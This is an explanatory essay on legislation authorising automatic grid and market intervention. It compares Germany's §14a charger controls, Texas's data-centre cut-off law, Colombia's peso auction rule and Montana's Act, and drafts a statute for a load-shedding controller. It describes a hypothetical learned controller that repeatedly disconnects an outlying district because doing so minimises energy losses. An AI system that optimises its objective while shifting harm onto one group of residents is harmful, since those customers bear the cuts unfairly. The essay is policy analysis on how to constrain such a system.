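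There are good reasons for some secrecy. Someone who knows which substations a controller relies on, or which readings make it disconnect customers, could use that knowledge to plan a blackout. Duff said that an intruder had entered Eversource's systems in April and reached customers' personal and financial information, so the threat to utilities is real. A trading firm loses money as soon as its strategy becomes public, because rivals will trade against it. The UK's amendment allows information to be shared only with foreign partners in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes intelligence alliance.

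But these reasons justify keeping only particular facts secret, and companies tend to apply them to the whole system. Some facts about a grid company would help residents of the outlying district a great deal and an attacker very little: that it uses a learned controller, that the controller's goal is to minimise losses, that no one approves its actions beforehand, and how many times each district lost power last year. Britain's lettered blocks for long power shortages and the list of data that Nasdaq's model uses are already public.

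A regulator could therefore publish the inventory, the goals and the yearly results by district, and keep the settings, network details and code confidential. Testers could publish their findings and report their methods privately. Elected members sometimes need more than the public version, for example to find out whether a regulator has ignored a bad test result. A small committee could hear that evidence in a closed session, provided the regulator was required to tell the committee that the test had taken place.

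## What would a law authorising automatic intervention contain?

Germany already lets electricity networks reduce the power to a household's car charger without asking the household. Texas has a statute for cutting off data centres in an emergency, and Colombia's central bank used to follow a published rule for intervening in the currency market. All three work by rules that people wrote in advance, and none relies on AI to decide when to act.

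| | Germany: car chargers and heat pumps | Texas: very large electricity users | Colombia: the peso |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Statute, with the detail in a regulator's decision | Statute, with the detail in a regulator's rules | Central-bank rule, not a statute |
| Trigger | A local network is in danger of overload | The grid has to shed load | The exchange rate moves a set percentage from its recent average |
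| Permitted action | Reduce the power a device draws | Cut the customer's supply | Auction options to buy or sell dollars |
| Limit | Each device can still draw at least 4.2 kW | Only users of 75 MW or more that connected after 2025 | A fixed sum per auction |
| Compensation | Lower network charges | None for emergency cuts | None; traders paid for the options |
| Review | Appeal to a court; three-yearly review of technical recommendations | State utility commission | The bank's board could change or suspend the rule |

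### Germany's car chargers and heat pumps

Section 14a of Germany's Energy Industry Act lets the federal network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, require network operators and customers to agree on the control of certain devices in return for lower network charges (gesetze.legal, *§ 14a EnWG*). In about a page, it lists the devices, including heat pumps, private car chargers and batteries, and the matters the regulator may decide. An earlier version left the rules to the federal government, which drafted them but never adopted them.

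The detailed rules are in the Bundesnetzagentur's *Beschluss BK6-22-300* (2023), a decision by a panel of three officials. Since January 2024, it has required network operators to connect new chargers and heat pumps, but allowed them to turn the devices down when the local network is in danger. Some operators had been reluctant to approve the devices because they feared overloaded cables.

Suppose 20 cars are charging in one street at 11 kW each, and the houses use another 120 kW. The total is 340 kW, but the transformer can carry only 250 kW. The operator has to cut 90 kW, which it can do by reducing each charger to 6.5 kW. A car that needs 30 kWh then takes about four and a half hours to charge instead of just under three. The operator may cut only as much as the danger requires, plus a margin for devices that are switched off or don't receive the command, so it may not simply reduce every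 charger to the 4.2 kW minimum. It also has to try milder remedies first, such as rerouting power, and it may not cut ordinary household supply.

The regulator presumes that an operator has acted promptly if it sends the command within five minutes of detecting the danger. It expects operators to automate detection. Fraunhofer CINES (2025), a German energy research group, notes that the regulator left open which methods operators may use to estimate the state of the network. A machine-learning model could therefore supply the estimate that triggers a cut.

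The rules on choosing which devices to turn down are the most useful for the load-shedding case. An energy supplier, EWE Vertrieb, wanted operators to turn down car chargers first, then heat pumps, then batteries. The regulator refused because the harm from a cut depends on the customer as well as the device. EAM Netz, a network company, pointed out that a device's position on the line can affect how much turning it down helps, but the regulator told operators to assume that all devices in a local network help equally. It wanted to keep an urgent process manageable, and the rule also stops operators from always picking the house at the end of the line.

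That protection applies only within the local network. An operator could turn down the chargers on a street with an old cable every winter evening and never turn down those on the next street. The consumer federation vzbv (2023) asked for a time limit on control, but the Bundesnetzagentur rejected one, reasoning that a last resort is justified for as long as the danger lasts. This is logical for a single evening, but over several years it leaves customers waiting for the operator to lay a better cable. Operators must reconsider their network plans after using this control, which should help.

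The compensation doesn't fix this. BDEW's *Empfehlungen zum Anschluss und Betrieb von steuerbaren Verbrauchseinrichtungen*, guidance from the energy industry's association, lists three versions: a flat reduction, a percentage reduction and a charge that varies by time of day. The flat reduction was worth roughly €110 to €190 a year when the rules began. Customers get it whether the operator limits their electricity use every day or never, so the operator has no financial reason to intervene sparingly. A payment that rose with the hours of intervention would be fairer.

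It is too early to say how well section 14a works. When the regulator made its decision, operators generally didn't measure their low-voltage lines in real time. A good test would be whether customers now get connected sooner, and how often operators turn down customers' devices afterwards. Operators have to publish their interventions, so data on how often this happens should be available.

### Texas and Colombia

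Texas passed Senate Bill 6 in 2025, when data centres were queuing to join its grid. It covers customers with a demand of at least 75 MW, roughly the peak use of 15,000 Texan homes. For those that connect after 2025, the local utility must have a procedure, and any necessary equipment, to cut their supply during load shedding. Certain critical industrial and gas facilities are exempt. Before load shedding begins, ERCOT, the grid operator, can require large customers to switch to their own backup generators or reduce their use.

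These cuts are less automatic than Germany's, because staff at ERCOT normally decide that the grid has to shed load. The law also provides for a separate service in which large customers compete to be paid for reducing demand with a day's notice. The mandatory power has applied to new connections only since January 2026, so there is little experience to judge it by. Its main attraction is that cutting off a data centre with backup generators does much less harm than cutting off a neighbourhood.

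Colombia's rule has produced better evidence. From 2002 the central bank compared the peso's official daily rate with its average over the previous 20 working days. If the difference exceeded a threshold, the bank auctioned options giving their holders the right to buy dollars from it or sell dollars to it. The threshold was 4 per cent for much of the time, so if the average was 2,500 pesos to the dollar, a rate below 2,400 or above 2,600 would trigger an auction. A typical auction covered $180 million. The board changed the threshold several times, so the rule constrained the bank's staff more than it constrained the board.

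Guido Kuersteiner, David Phillips and Mauricio Villamizar-Villegas studied the rule in *Effective Sterilized Foreign Exchange Intervention?* (2018). The effect of an intervention is usually hard to measure, because central banks step in when a currency is already behaving unusually. The rule let the researchers compare days when the exchange rate had just crossed the threshold with days when it had just missed it. Those days were otherwise much alike, so any later difference in the exchange rate probably came from the intervention. They found an effect that faded within two or three weeks.

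Apart from any effect on speed or fairness, a sharp threshold makes it easier for a legislature to find out whether its mandate works. Evaluation is easier if the law requires intervention at 4 per cent than if it requires it "when necessary". Germany has thousands of local networks, so researchers could evaluate such a mandate there if all operators used a common trigger. They couldn't do this for emergency load shedding, which happens too rarely.

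### Montana requires a policy, not a switch

Montana's Right to Compute Act, which the governor signed in April 2025, is one of the few laws that specifically mention infrastructure under AI control. An earlier version of the bill would have required a way to shut the AI down and required operators to be able to return to human control within a reasonable time. The enacted law does not require a shutdown mechanism, though people often say it does.

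The enacted text is much weaker. If AI controls all or part of a critical facility, the operator must write a risk management policy that takes account of a recognised framework, such as the US government's voluntary one. The operator can write it after deploying the system, and no regulator has to approve it. The Act doesn't require a way to switch the AI off, though a sensible policy would include one.

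Most of Montana's Act restricts the state's power to limit people's use of computers, allowing only limits that are demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. The Act also covers AI-controlled infrastructure, but it is not a mandate for automatic intervention in any useful sense because it contains no trigger for intervention, no limit on what the AI may do and no remedy.

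### Telling the legislature within 72 hours

In *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems*, Malik, Nayak and colleagues (2026) propose that governments notify a legislative committee within 72 hours of authorising an autonomous cyber weapon. The duty would cover offensive systems that can start an operation without human approval and might affect civilian infrastructure. The notice would identify the targets and foreseeable side effects, and confirm that officials had established who was responsible and whether the operation was proportionate. The committee would later publish a redacted summary.

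A government could easily send a reassuring but empty notice. The committee could therefore hold a closed session to question the technical staff who carried out the internal review. Malik and colleagues argue that keeping a false story consistent through several rounds of questions is harder than writing a false document. They know of no direct test of this in secret oversight, so such questioning remains a plausible design idea.

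A study of oversight bodies in six democracies found that at most one, the US intelligence committees, could lawfully receive such a notice today. The laws that let the other committees see secret material often bar them from looking at particular operations. Britain's committee, for example, can't normally examine an operation that is still under way. The researchers did the scoring themselves and checked it with three runs of a language model, which agreed on the main result, though a second legal specialist would have been a better check.

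They also identify a loophole in their own proposal. If the duty begins when officials make an internal finding, officials can avoid it by never making one. They therefore propose attaching the duty to the decision to deploy.

That solution and the right to question the people who tested the system suit power grids well, but other parts don't. A grid company doesn't need to surprise anyone, so it can notify the legislature before it switches on a controller instead of three days later, and most of the notice can be public. The exemption for defensive systems would have to go, because a load-shedding controller exists to protect the grid and could count as defensive. The notice should also cover the deployment and not each action, since a report on a disconnection that ended two days ago is useful to a committee only if something went wrong.

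### Law that software can check

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) makes a second proposal, called the Autonomy Under Law Architecture. An independent register would list each AI system and link it to an identified person or company that is legally responsible for it. Each system would also carry a "smart legal instrument", a set of legal terms cryptographically linked to it. Before each action, software would check the action against those terms and the law in force at that moment. Revoking the system's authority would work as a legal kill switch.

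The register would suit a grid controller, because a regulator could look up who is responsible for it. Simple numerical limits would also work, because software can check in milliseconds that the frequency is below 48.9 Hz, that a command would disconnect no more than 100 MW, and that the company's authority hasn't expired. Those checks should run on the equipment itself, because the connection to a central register might fail in the same emergency.

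Terms that need interpretation are poorly suited to such a law, because no program can calculate whether a disconnection is "proportionate" in the half-second available, at least not in a way that a court would have to accept. Updating the controller automatically whenever the law changes is also risky. If parliament changed the order of disconnection at midnight and the controller applied it a second later, nobody would have tested the new order in a simulated emergency. Revoking a controller's authority would need the same tested fallback as any other kill switch on a grid.

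Blycha and colleagues designed the system mainly for AI agents from different companies that deal with one another, where it is often unclear who authorised what. The questions they leave open include the system's legislative basis, how to run the register and how to test the system in practice. A legislature could adopt the register and the numerical limits without waiting for the rest.

### A mandate for the load-shedding controller

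The hypothetical city has ten districts of equal size. Its learned controller tends to disconnect the outlying district because that minimises energy losses. A statute for the city could have nine clauses.

1. Purpose. The controller may disconnect customers only to stop the grid from collapsing. The company may not use it to save money or to reduce energy losses.
2. Trigger. The controller may act only when the frequency is below 48.9 Hz, and may disconnect no more than 10 per cent of the city's demand. If that isn't enough, the ordinary relays do the rest.
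3. Order of disconnection. Large users that have agreed to it lose power first. If a district must follow, the controller chooses from three that a public draw has picked. The regulator repeats the draw every year and after every disconnection. A district that has lost power stays out of the draw until seven others have had their turn.
4. Protected users. Hospitals, waterworks and emergency services stay connected. The company gives a backup battery to every household that depends on medical equipment, and tests it each year.
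5. Logging. The controller records its readings, its software version, the districts it could have chosen and the one it chose. The regulator automatically receives a copy.
6. Fallback. If the controller fails or someone switches it off, relays take over and follow the order of the latest draw. The company tests the changeover every year.
7. Reporting. Before the company first uses the controller or changes its goal, the regulator gives the legislature and the public the results of simulated emergencies for each district. After a real disconnection, the company reports to the regulator within a day and to the public within a month.
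8. Remedy. Every household that loses power receives a fixed payment without having to claim it. Residents can ask a court to enforce the order of disconnection, and the statute does not shield the company from claims for negligence.
9. Expiry. The company's authority to use the controller ends after five years unless the legislature renews it. The relays then take over.

The third clause matters most, and is the one a German parliament would probably have to settle itself. It leaves the controller some choice, since otherwise there would be no reason to have one, but the controller can disconnect any one district in at most one emergency out of eight. Over 10,000 simulated emergencies, that is at most 1,250 cuts per district, compared with 1,000 under an even split.

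Choosing fairly whom to disconnect can give the grid slightly less relief. In the earlier example, disconnecting 10 MW in the outlying district gives 10.5 MW of relief, because losses fall too, but disconnecting 10 MW in the centre gives only 10.1 MW, about 4 per cent less. The company can make up the difference by using batteries or disconnecting a few more large users. If it can't, it should have to show the legislature why not.

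The clause requires a new draw every year because emergencies are too rare for a rota alone to be enough. Great Britain went 11 years between its last two. If the list of three districts stayed fixed until the next emergency, their residents would carry all the risk from the controller for a decade.

The fourth clause provides batteries because a relay at a substation disconnects a whole circuit and can't keep one house on it connected. Smart meters might eventually make it possible to keep individual houses connected. German-style control of car chargers and heat pumps could also reduce the number of people who lose power, but only in a shortage that operators can see coming, because a command may take five minutes, which is too slow when the frequency is falling by 0.25 Hz a second.

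Paying households that lose power spreads the cost of a cut more evenly. If 10,000 households in a district each receive €20, the bill is €200,000, or about €2.20 for each of the 90,000 households that kept their power. A company that had to pay part of the bill would also have a reason to keep enough generation in reserve.

### Would the law go out of date?

A statute that describes today's controllers could be obsolete before its five-year term ends. Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) argue in *The Digital Gorilla* that testing and certification regimes assume regulators can specify a system's risks in advance, an assumption that fits poorly with systems that adapt. They would go much further than a new statute and treat some AI systems as a fourth kind of power in society, alongside people, the state and companies.

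A law authorising a load-shedding controller probably doesn't need to specify the technology it uses. The mandate limits when the controller acts, how much load it disconnects and how often each district loses power. Those limits make sense whether the controller is a neural network, a language model or something not yet invented.

Section 14a shows how a law can leave room for change. The statute lists night storage heaters among the devices that operators may control but lets the regulator decide otherwise, and the regulator left them out because they aren't flexible enough to help. The regulator also dropped a proposed list of technical requirements for estimating the state of the network. It asked instead for a standard on how reliably an estimate detects real danger and avoids false alarms, and operators may use any method that meets it. The industry's technical guidance changes even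 faster, and the engineering body VDE FNN has already revised one of its documents to reflect early experience.

The drawback of this flexibility is that each layer moves decisions further from parliament. The Bundesnetzagentur asked the network operators to draft the technical definition of a "danger" to the network, which determines when they may use their own power to intervene. The operators know the equipment best, and the regulator can reject their draft, but they benefit from a low threshold. In the load-shedding mandate, the statute should therefore keep the trigger and the order of disconnection, while the regulator can set the format of the logs.

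### Could people game a published trigger?

The risk of manipulation depends on who can set off the trigger and what they gain by it. Traders might push the peso over its threshold, much as a fund might push bond prices down to set off automatic purchases. Colombia's fixed auction size limited the possible profit. But if traders often pushed the rate across the threshold on purpose, days just above it would no longer be comparable with days just below, which would weaken the evidence based on comparing them.

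Grid frequency is much harder to manipulate. Moving it far enough to trigger an intervention would take the loss of about as much generation as a large power station provides, and hardly anyone would profit from the blackout that followed. An attacker might try anyway, but keeping the trigger secret would not prevent that.

People are more likely to game the definitions. A developer in Texas might plan a data centre of 74 MW to stay below the threshold. German customers might have installed several small heat pumps instead of one large one, so the rules add up the power of all the heat pumps behind each connection, according to Ohra Energie's *Steuerbare Verbrauchseinrichtungen*. The regulator also included portable car chargers to close a loophole. It raised the guaranteed minimum from 3.7 to 4.2 kW partly because a lower figure might have led people to charge their cars on a single phase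 (one of the three wires in their supply), which can overload parts of the network.

In the hypothetical city, the company has the most opportunity to cheat. It could split the outlying district in two, giving each half its own place in the draw. The regulator should therefore fix the district boundaries for the life of the mandate. The company could also save money by holding less generation in reserve and relying on the controller more often. The payments to households and a separate minimum for reserves discourage this.

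### Can legislators understand what they approve?

San Diego's council approved streetlights without discussing their cameras, and passed its surveillance ordinance only afterwards. A legislature could easily approve a neural network in the same way. Few legislators could judge how the network was trained, and a long technical briefing might only make them think they had judged it.

They can judge the results instead, using the figures for each district that the seventh clause requires. Those figures are only as reliable as the simulation, so a committee should be able to question the people who ran it, as Malik and colleagues suggest for cyber weapons. The committee could usefully ask which emergencies they left out.

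Legislators can also scrutinise rules that they have delegated. While section 14a's detailed rules were still a draft, the conservative opposition in the German parliament put formal written questions about them to the government, which had to reply (the Bundesregierung's *Eckpunktepapier § 14a des Energiewirtschaftgesetzes*). The opposition could ask these questions because the regulator had published its first proposals for consultation; nobody could have done the same for a setting that an engineer had chosen privately.

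Even with understanding, nine districts can outvote the tenth. A majority can remove the limit of one emergency in eight when the mandate comes up for renewal, which would end the protection it gives the outlying district. A constitutional right to equal treatment would be harder to remove, but it would help only in countries where courts are willing to apply it to a power cut.
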